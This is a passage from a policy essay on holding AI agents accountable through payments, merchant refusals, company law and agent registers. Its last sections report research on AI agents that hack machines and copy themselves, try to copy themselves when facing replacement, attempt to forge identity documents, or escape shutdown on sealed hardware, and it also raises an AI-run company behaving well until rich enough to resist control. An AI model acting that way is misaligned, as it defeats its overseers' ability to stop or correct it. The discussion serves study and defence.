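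Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025 as a way for software agents to buy things such as data from websites. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", an old and rarely used web status code. When an agent requests data, the website returns this code and a price. The agent then signs a payment from its wallet, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, such as a dollar. The website checks the payment and sends the data, all within seconds.

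| Method | Who can stop the agent | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Owner or her bank | From the next charge | Payments already approved; other purchases on the card stop too |
| Visa or Mastercard agent token | Owner, her bank or the card network | From the next charge | Payments already approved |
| AP2 mandate | Owner, or the bank or wallet company behind the payment | When the mandate expires, or once they refuse it | Whatever the underlying payment method can't reverse |
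| x402 with a hosted wallet | Owner or the wallet company | From the next payment | Completed payments, which have no chargeback |
| x402 with a key only the agent holds | The stablecoin's issuer | After the issuer identifies the address and agrees to freeze it | Completed payments, and money the agent has moved elsewhere |

Reliable figures for the volume of payments through these systems are hard to find. Transaction counts for x402 are especially misleading, because a payment can be worth a fraction of a cent and a developer can generate thousands of them by testing.

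Card payments fit the responsible-person rule best. A bank has to identify its customer before it issues a card, so every token can be traced to a person or a company. Parliament could require banks to refuse a token unless that customer accepts responsibility for the agent. A wallet that a program created for itself has no identified customer who could accept that responsibility.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

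Merchants can also refuse to deal with an agent, even if its owner and her bank are willing to pay. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether the law supports that refusal. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account when the user asks. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

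On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that the assistant entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

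The appeals court held that Perplexity's assistant was a tool and not a person, so it could not "access" Amazon's computers under the CFAA. The users did that, through their own computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges also worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. The court kept its ruling narrow and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

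Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then relied more on its contracts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

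The case is still open. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling depended on users' own computers making the connection. A court could reasonably rule differently on a version of the product in which Perplexity's servers handled more of that connection.

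The appeals court treated the user as the one who acts, which made it easier to say who is responsible for an agent. But this also left Amazon with the awkward remedy of suing its own customers, which few shops want to do. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, says websites need to be able to keep out hostile software but will claim more control than they need. He also says people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms.

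Amazon's motives are mixed too. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, which would worry any shop. Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant. As with OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Amazon was protecting its customers or holding back a competitor.

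Amazon could block Muse without first winning a lawsuit, so a merchant's practical power depends mainly on whether it can recognise an agent. Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, which gives developers an incentive to disguise theirs. A legislature could reduce that incentive by giving merchants a clear right to refuse agents that hide what they are or have no responsible person, while limiting their right to refuse agents that comply. This would not stop the importer's fraudulent supplier from accepting her agent.

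### Payments without a bank

The spam studies may overstate how much power banks will have over AI agents. Cards brought in over 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy that McCoy had studied earlier. When sellers of pirated software lost their merchant accounts, some tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues found that this did not work. Human shoppers prefer a familiar way to pay, but an AI agent buying data from another agent could use a stablecoin as easily as a card.

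If the agent keeps its own cryptocurrency, no bank can close its account, but the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address. In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of its USDC stablecoin on the day the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The Treasury had published the addresses, whereas the importer would first have to find out where her money had gone and persuade the issuer that it was stolen. By then the thief could have exchanged the stablecoin for bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

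Exchanges can also enforce rules when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In most large markets they must identify their customers, and they can refuse deposits from suspicious addresses. These controls work against a thief who wants to buy a house, but they are much less effective against an agent that earns stablecoins, pays for its servers with them and never needs to convert them.

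Some harmful conduct involves no payment. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate with a free model on his own laptop makes no payment that a bank could block, and criminals who run agents on hijacked computers don't pay for the hardware. Payment controls work much better on businesses, which have to collect money from strangers and usually want to spend it in the ordinary economy. Even an agent that earns its own income will probably need a bank account to rent an office or hire people. It can't pass the bank's identity check itself, so a person would have to open the account in their own name or form a company to hold it.

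## Company registration and registers of AI agents

A person who forms a company to hold an agent's bank account has to register the company with a government. Registration gives the company a legal identity, so it can sign contracts, own property, open accounts and go to court in its own name. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a business also has to register the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers. Without that record, a creditor such as an unpaid supplier would first have to track down the shareholders.

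A government can take most of this away. California suspends companies that don't pay their taxes, and a suspended company can't sue, defend itself in court or reliably enforce its contracts. In the United Kingdom, a dissolved company's property passes to the Crown. These are serious threats to a business that plans to stay open, but they don't stop its software from running. If the registrar struck off the importer's company, her agent could keep sending payment instructions until the bank noticed that the company had been dissolved.

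### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 two American states used their power over OpenAI's legal form to influence how it handled AI safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charitable assets. Either could have sued to block the plan. An investment round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

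Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions. Delaware put its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California agreed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main ones were:

- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
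- A committee of the Foundation can order safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, and its chair cannot sit on the new company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These conditions are firmer than the 2023 promises to the White House because two officials with the power to sue agreed to them. But the committee that can halt a release still belongs to OpenAI, and the company's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing less than nine months after the agreement. California's attorney general, who had approved the restructuring, later sued OpenAI.

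The states had this leverage only because OpenAI needed something from them. A rival that began as an ordinary company would not need it. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but closing a large AI developer would hurt its customers and employees so badly that few people would believe the threat. Companies can also move their legal home to another state, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

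### Companies with no human members

Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing American law might let software run a company with no human owners. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
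3. She gives the company some money and resigns, leaving it without members.
4. The company continues to exist, and nobody has the power to overrule the program.

The program never becomes a legal person under this arrangement. The LLC already is one, and the program decides what the LLC does.

The last step, leaving the LLC without members, is legally doubtful. Under a widely used model statute, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, though Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override that rule. Delaware's statute is stricter. A memberless LLC there dissolves unless a representative of the last member agrees to continue it and brings in a new member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not read such provisions as permission for a permanently ownerless business. He seems more likely to be right, because legislatures wrote the provisions for more ordinary problems,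 such as an owner's death. No court appears to have decided the question. The idea is harder to apply to corporations, because Delaware requires their directors to be human.

The dispute may matter less than it appears to, because an LLC with a single inattentive member has much the same problem. If the importer's nephew owns an LLC, lets an agent run it and never reads his email, the company has a human member but nobody is supervising the agent.

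Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, treated Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because the police would have no controller to arrest. Owning a company would also let an algorithm trade under an ordinary business name without revealing that it was an algorithm. LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this, since they compete for incorporations and a company can move to a place with looser rules. But his account gives too little weight to banks. An American bank must identify an individual who controls a company before opening the company's first account, and a company controlled only by a program has no such individual.

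Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 tried to settle the matter by denying that AI can be a legal person. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person in it is the LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more direct and would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, recognise organisations that people govern through blockchain software.

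### Who owns the company

The registers of many American states don't show who owns an LLC. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware and Wyoming require little more than the company's name and a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts its legal papers. An investigator who traces a fraudulent AI agent to a Wyoming LLC may therefore find only a firm that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies.

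Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimated that about 32.6 million companies would have to report. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, and they don't have to name American owners.

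FinCEN's exemption reflects a reasonable concern about the burden on small businesses, most of which have nothing to hide, but it leaves a large gap in AI enforcement. A law requiring every agent to have a company behind it achieves little if nobody knows who owns or controls the company. Banks often know, and the American export rule on remote access now requires some data centres to ask.

### Three designs for registering AI systems

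A supplier also can't learn from a company register whether the agent that placed an order was authorized to place it. Three proposals would register AI systems as well as companies. Hadfield proposes government registers of advanced models and of agents. Arbel and colleagues would have agents act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would tie each agent to a legal person and check its authority before it acts.

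| | Hadfield's registers | A-corp | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Developers, for advanced models; an accountable person or company, for most agents | The human owners of the A-corp | The person or company answerable for the agent |
| Who checks | Businesses that buy a model's services or deal with an agent | Businesses and platforms that deal with an agent | Software attached to the agent, and the other party's software |
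| What refusal costs | The model loses its lawful business customers, or the agent its trading partners | The agent can't make contracts or use the company's money | The act doesn't go ahead, and a revoked agent loses every partner in the system |
| What remains unproven | Whether buyers would check often enough | Whether AI agents would respond to the threat of losing assets | Whether it works outside a design document |

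#### Registers with an off-switch

Hadfield first proposed the model register in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it had used to train a model, where the data came from, how it had tested the model and what risks it knew of. The model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield wants to give officials the knowledge they need to write sensible rules later.

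Buyers would do most of the enforcement. Under this plan, a business would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers already do for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and law-abiding businesses would have to stop using it.

In the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within hours, so a register would have added little speed. It would probably have been more useful against a foreign developer that ignored the letter, because its American customers would still have had to stop using the model. But suspension from the register would have been as blunt as the letter, since it affects every customer of the model.

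Suspending a model's registration also takes effect only when buyers check the register. Hadfield suggests that software could confirm a model's registration with each request. If a customer's software checked only once a day, a suspended model could keep working for almost 24 hours. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that has downloaded an open-weight model should have to check the register before using it internally.

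The register of agents would let people find out whom to sue. Hadfield uses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million by selling products online. The agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and perhaps hire people. Under today's law, the user is the obvious person to hold responsible for all this, but a warehouse owner who wasn't paid might have no way of finding out who the user is.

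A legislature could make the user or the developer strictly liable and require every agent to carry a public link to that person. It could also let agents own property and be sued themselves, in which case they would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Hadfield thinks the law may well develop that way, and either approach would require a register.

#### The A-corp

An A-corp would have human owners, but AI systems would run it.

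1. The owners register the company and disclose that they own it. A later sale takes effect only once they record it publicly.
2. An AI manager receives the owner key, a secret code that lets its holder sign anything on the company's behalf.
3. The manager gives other agents limited tokens, such as permission to spend up to $100.
4. A supplier's software checks the agent's signature and permissions against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second.
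5. The company is bound by anything that a valid key or token has signed.

Under the last rule, an A-corp could not escape a contract by showing that an employee had no authority to sign it, as an ordinary company sometimes can. If somebody hijacked the importer's AI manager and its owner key, the thief could commit everything the company had. Arbel and colleagues accept this because it gives the key holder a strong reason to protect the key. The rule is harsh for a small business, and the importer would be wise to keep most of her money outside the A-corp.

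Limited liability would let her do that. Arbel and colleagues would normally cap the owners' losses at what they had invested, partly to encourage people to use the form. This brings back the judgment-proof problem. They answer that courts could still make owners pay if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud, and that legislatures could expand the owners' liability if experience showed a need. But victims would still have to sue to find out whether a court would make the owners pay. A surety bond would be more dependable. Kevin Werbach's registration proposal, which Blycha and colleagues describe, would require one for the highest of its three tiers, so that some money would be available before anything went wrong.

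The A-corp as described so far identifies the human responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which means telling one AI agent from another well enough to influence the agent itself. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. AI systems are much harder to tell apart than twins, because they can copy themselves, split up and disappear within minutes.

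The A-corp would make it unnecessary to count individual AI systems. Every system in the company would depend on the same pool of money and compute, and a court could take some of that pool when any of them broke the law. A manager that wanted to achieve its goals would therefore grant broad powers only to systems that shared those goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose lawsuits, run out of money and close.

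This theory is elegant but has little evidence behind it. It assumes that AI managers will obey the law today to protect their company's future resources. The purchasing test by Okamoto and colleagues showed that the prospect of a fine can make a model less obedient. A model whose training rewarded finishing the current task might also give very little weight to next year's budget.

Letting AI systems accumulate wealth is also risky, because an A-corp could behave well until it was rich enough to resist control. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems with harmful goals would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. Confiscation protects people only if the state acts before the company has spent the money or moved it abroad.

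Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. Deceptive agents would lie about their identity, criminals would prefer anonymous partners, and honest businesses might avoid checking to save money. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no choice of agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check, with joint liability for businesses that fail to check. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

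#### AULA

AULA comes closest to the rule that an agent must have a responsible person and must stop when that person withdraws authority. It would handle the importer's agent roughly as follows.

1. The importer registers the agent. The public record shows that an identified legal person stands behind it but doesn't name her. The registrar knows who she is.
2. She signs a mandate that software can read, which might limit the agent to payments below $10,000.
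3. Before each payment, a separate program called a legal interlock compares the payment with the mandate. It can allow the payment, block it, ask her, or refer it to another system for a decision.
4. The supplier's software checks the agent's credentials against the public record.
5. If she withdraws the agent's authority, the system tells the agent's interlock and its trading partners. It also cancels the credentials of any other agents to which hers had delegated work.

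The interlock doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to obey, a considerable advantage given the mixed results of the obedience tests. But it protects her only if every payment must go through it. If the agent had also saved her card number, it could pay the fraudster directly, and the fraudster would have no reason to check its credentials.

Revocation may also take time to reach everyone. A supplier whose software hasn't received the revocation can still accept the agent's credentials until they expire. If credentials last 24 hours, the agent could keep ordering goods from that supplier for up to a day. Five-minute credentials would reduce the danger, but the agent would have to renew them 288 times a day, and a brief fault in the renewal system would stop legitimate agents too.

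Some parts of a mandate are easy to automate, such as a spending limit or an expiry date, but others are not, such as a duty to act reasonably. AULA lets the parties name a person or an AI model to judge the harder clauses, though a person may be too slow and an AI model may be unreliable.

Blycha and colleagues have yet to write the detailed specification for the protocol that would carry an agent's credentials between organisations, and they list testing as an open question. The nearest evidence they cite comes from an Australian study that put a layer of checking software around ten AI models. The models' refusal rates differed by as much as 95.9 percentage points without the software and 21.9 points with it, which suggests that outside software can make very different models behave more alike. However, a companion study of a similar system limited its recommendations to answering single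 questions and excluded agents that act on their own.

### Early agent registers

Singapore is among the governments that have taken the idea furthest. It is building an internal register to track the ownership and activity of AI agents used by about 150,000 public officers, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). This is a sensible place to start because the government employs the officers and can block unregistered agents from its systems.

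A national register would be much harder to enforce. On 4 November 2026, a minister told Parliament that Singapore's government was still assessing whether the country needed one, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. Officials are working with technology companies to adapt the domain name system, the internet's address book, to identify agents. In October, four companies demonstrated a version that verified agents' identities during transactions across separate platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*.

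One of those companies, GoDaddy, already runs a private register. GoDaddy says the register links an agent to a domain name, but confirms the organisation behind the agent only if the agent has gone through extended verification. A domain name shows that two messages came from the same source, but not whom to sue. Private registers also bind only the people who join them, so Hadfield thinks a public one would be necessary to protect everyone else.

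### Registration duties in New York, Europe and China

States are further along in registering AI developers than in registering agents. New York's RAISE Act, which covers advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most advanced models. They must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

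The state will know which companies it is dealing with and whom to contact, but it won't approve their models before release. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine is only 0.6% of $500 million, so a developer could treat it as a cost of doing business. New York also leaves out the most distinctive part of Hadfield's design, the requirement that a developer's customers check that it has registered.

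The European Union's AI Act requires developers with no office in the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before they offer a general-purpose model in the Union, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the regulator why. In Kraakman's terms, the representative is a whistleblower, but the developer pays it, so it may be tempted to overlook violations to keep the client. Officials can question the representative in Europe, but the representative can't switch off a model running in California or Shenzhen.

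China's system comes closest to a licence. Companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must assess those services themselves and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the filing before the service can launch. Hadfield mentions a draft standard that required models to answer a set share of test questions "correctly". The 2024 version set the pass mark at 90%, and many of the questions concern politically forbidden content. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. Apps that use an already accepted model go through a simpler local registration.

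Other companies help enforce China's registration system. In August 2023, shortly before the rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed dozens of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese app store. A company that wants Chinese customers therefore has good reason to register, but the rules exempt models that companies use only internally. China's experience shows that a government can use a register to control which AI products reach the public, and can easily use the same register for censorship.

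### How registers fail

A complete register can still list the wrong person, because that person may be a nominee, someone who lends their name to a company that another person controls. A fraudster could similarly pay a student $500 to register an AI agent, and the victim would then find a real person with a real address but no money. Since November 2025 the United Kingdom has required new company directors to verify their identity. This stops people from registering fictitious directors, but it can't show whether the person registered makes the decisions.

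Identity checks are often weaker than the law suggests. For *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 study, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. A country that worries about badly run foreign registers should look at its own company-formation firms too.

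Differences between countries still matter, because agents can deal with suppliers anywhere. Arbel and colleagues want countries to recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. Blycha and colleagues cite ship registration as a precedent, but it is a worrying one, because shipowners commonly register vessels in countries to which they have little connection, often for lower taxes and lighter rules. If German suppliers had to accept agents from every foreign register, the least careful registrar would in effect set the standard for Germany.

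If 500 copies of the importer's agent share one registered identity and one copy starts paying a fraudster, suspending that identity also stops the other 499. AULA would avoid this by giving each copy its own entry, linked to the agent that created it. If a million agents each made 17 copies a day, the register would receive about 200 new entries every second. Computers can handle that rate, but an investigator would have to search through billions of expired records. A copy made outside the system would have no entry, and only businesses that check the register would turn it away.

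Those checks are probably the weakest part of all three designs. Suppose 95% of suppliers check the register, and a suspended agent approaches 50 of them at random. The chance that all 50 will refuse it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the agent has a 92% chance of finding at least one that will deal with it. If 99% of suppliers checked, it would still have a 39% chance.

Arbel and colleagues cite web browsers as proof that software can verify identities at scale, since browsers check websites' security certificates billions of times a day. But browsers are less reliable at catching cancelled certificates. They have commonly allowed a connection when they couldn't confirm that a certificate was still valid, because otherwise a single broken server could have made thousands of websites unreachable. Businesses would face the same choice whenever an agent register went offline, and many would rather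 keep selling to agents they couldn't check than lose the sales.

A legislature could get better results by giving banks and card networks the main duty to check, since there are far fewer of them than merchants. An agent that found a careless supplier would still need a bank willing to send the money.

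## AI agents that depend on no lawful supplier

An agent may not need a bank. Suppose a thief copies the software behind the importer's agent and runs it on hijacked computers, using an open-weight model and cryptocurrency that only the agent can spend, with no registered company. The importer's bank can protect her money by freezing her account, but the copy could go on to defraud other businesses, and it would have no cloud contract, model subscription or bank account for anyone to cancel.

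Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in tests, mostly under conditions that favoured the agent. Other parts are still only arguments.

| What the agent needs | What tests or working systems have shown | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| A model | An open-weight model can copy itself to poorly protected servers | Whether a model small enough for cheap household devices can do the same |
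| Computing power | Agents can rent machines in simulations and take over vulnerable ones in tests | Whether they can find and keep enough real machines |
| Money | Agents can send cryptocurrency and issue their own tokens | Whether they can earn a steady income without a person's help |
| Identity | Every model failed a simple identity check in 2025 | Whether newer models could pass a real bank's check |
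| Survival | Copies have worked for long enough to make further copies | Whether they would last for months while people tried to remove them |

### What agents could do in 2025

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a baseline from 2025, tests the skills an AI system would need to spread copies of itself across the internet, known as autonomous replication. The system would have to obtain its own weights, install them on new machines, get money or computing power, and keep control of those machines. The tests simulated outside services, such as cloud providers, where possible.

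Agents dealt well with suppliers that required few checks. They could navigate a computing provider's website, rent a machine of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They also had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a know-your-customer check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity card, although some models tried to draw the card with basic graphics software.

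The institute concluded that agents would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected agents to do substantially better on the identity check as image generators improved. An agent with some money might not need better image generators, because it could pay a person to pass the check.

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would score above 50% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). Ten attempts are realistic when failure has no consequences, as when searching for a badly protected computer, but less so at a bank, which may block an applicant after the first forged document.

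RepliBench separately tested the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found no credible threat of self-replication at the time but saw rapid improvement. An agent probably can't replicate if it fails an essential task, but it might still be unable to combine the skills even if it passes every task.

### Replication from start to finish

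In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model running on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%).

The Claude models installed an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series. They were not copying themselves, because their own weights stayed with Anthropic. A smaller model in the series, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy itself, in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction from a person.

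These success rates are weak evidence of how an agent would do against real companies. Each target had one deliberately simple flaw and no layers of defence, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. The targets also needed powerful graphics processors, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers with exploitable flaws would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

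Other researchers have built a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it infects, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*. AI can therefore run on stolen computing power in research conditions, but that is still far from having a lasting supply.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Household devices are much easier to find than powerful servers, and their owners rarely check them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on whether such devices could be enough for an AI model to replicate itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives many of the numbers.

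In one experiment, a model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often less than a word) a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes. A hosted chatbot typically writes that much in well under a minute.

Another experiment tested whether a model could spread through a simplified network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. With 744 billion parameters, it was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other open-weight models tested could finish without GLM-5.2's help.

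The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also removed some security measures from the test and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. The experiments showed a small model running slowly on cheap hardware and a large model spreading a small one, but not a small model spreading itself across cheap hardware, which the agent in the thief's plan would have to do.

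### The forecast and its critics

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. The forecast relies on an index of general ability, but the small models failed because they made mistakes over a long sequence of steps. A model could improve on the index and still make such mistakes.

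A more capable model would still be slow on a TV box. Anthropic estimated that the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new host, which at 0.39 tokens a second is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Ordinary malware can start working within seconds.

An agent that replicates slowly can still spread widely. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of one agent's work, but every new copy would share that work. If the number of infected devices doubled every five days and nobody removed the agent from any of them, one device would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 15 weeks.

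Anthropic estimated that a network of about two million such devices would provide only as much computing power for running models as roughly 40 H100s. At the $2 an hour per H100 assumed earlier, renting that many would cost $1,920 a day, so an agent with a little money would do much better to rent than to hijack televisions. Identity checks at cloud providers are therefore useful even if they only push an agent onto hardware this slow.

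Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis (Geo News, 2026). He called Anthropic's work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells hosted models that compete with open-weight ones.

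Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said its likelihood was unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The evidence supports her view better than it supports alarm or dismissal. Martin is right that the experiments don't show an immediate crisis, but we can't infer from the TV boxes' speed in 2026 what smaller models and better devices will be able to do in a few years.

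People have already suspected rogue AI without evidence. In November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated an acquaintance's theory that "superintelligence" might be behind outages at several companies and the Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a router installation and a software bug.

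### Money and motive

An independent agent would not need to earn much. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that Air and colleagues say costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. That comes to about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A single $12,000 payment stolen from the importer would cover 8 to 16 months of rent. Stopping the first few thefts therefore protects the victims and keeps the agent short of money for computers.

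It is less clear why an agent would try to become independent. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In other researchers' tests, models have sometimes tried to copy themselves when they faced replacement or pressure to keep a service running. For now, such an agent is more likely to come from a criminal who launches it deliberately. The criminal would be legally responsible for it, but investigators would have to find them, and an arrest might not stop the copies.

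In 2024, METR described the wider danger of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without human control. This was largely an analysis of what future models might do. In a 2026 report summarised by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that models could now run small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. Those deployments would use the company's own computers, so the company could still switch them off if it noticed them.

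### Agents without an owner

Some developers want agents to be independent. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines agents built on blockchains and other networks that no single company runs. It describes six layers at which control can become dispersed: the model, its training, the computers, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity and its ownership. Partial gaps in control at several layers can add up, even if no layer is fully decentralised.

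Hu and Rong distinguish two ways governance can then fail. In an "accountability gap", nobody can identify a person or company to hold responsible. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can't change or stop the system. The A-corp from the previous section would help with the accountability gap by naming human owners, but not with the incapacitation gap if those owners had no way to switch their agents off.

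Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, a working system in which AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their tokens reach a certain market value. It has produced five generations of agents. The agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look inside. Hu and Rong say the people who launched the agents can't inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

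The agents can still be stopped. The seal keeps a machine's operator from reading the agent's data, but not from unplugging the machine. The agents would also run out of money if people stopped buying their tokens. But no single person can stop all of them. An investigator would have to find every host, and operators have little indication of which agent a sealed machine is running.

Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency-mixing service from the payments section. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and the service kept running. But studies Hu and Rong cite found that American sanctions had sharply reduced its transactions, because intermediaries stopped dealing with it. The case therefore also supports the use of leverage points, since the authorities made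 the service much less useful even though they couldn't delete its code.

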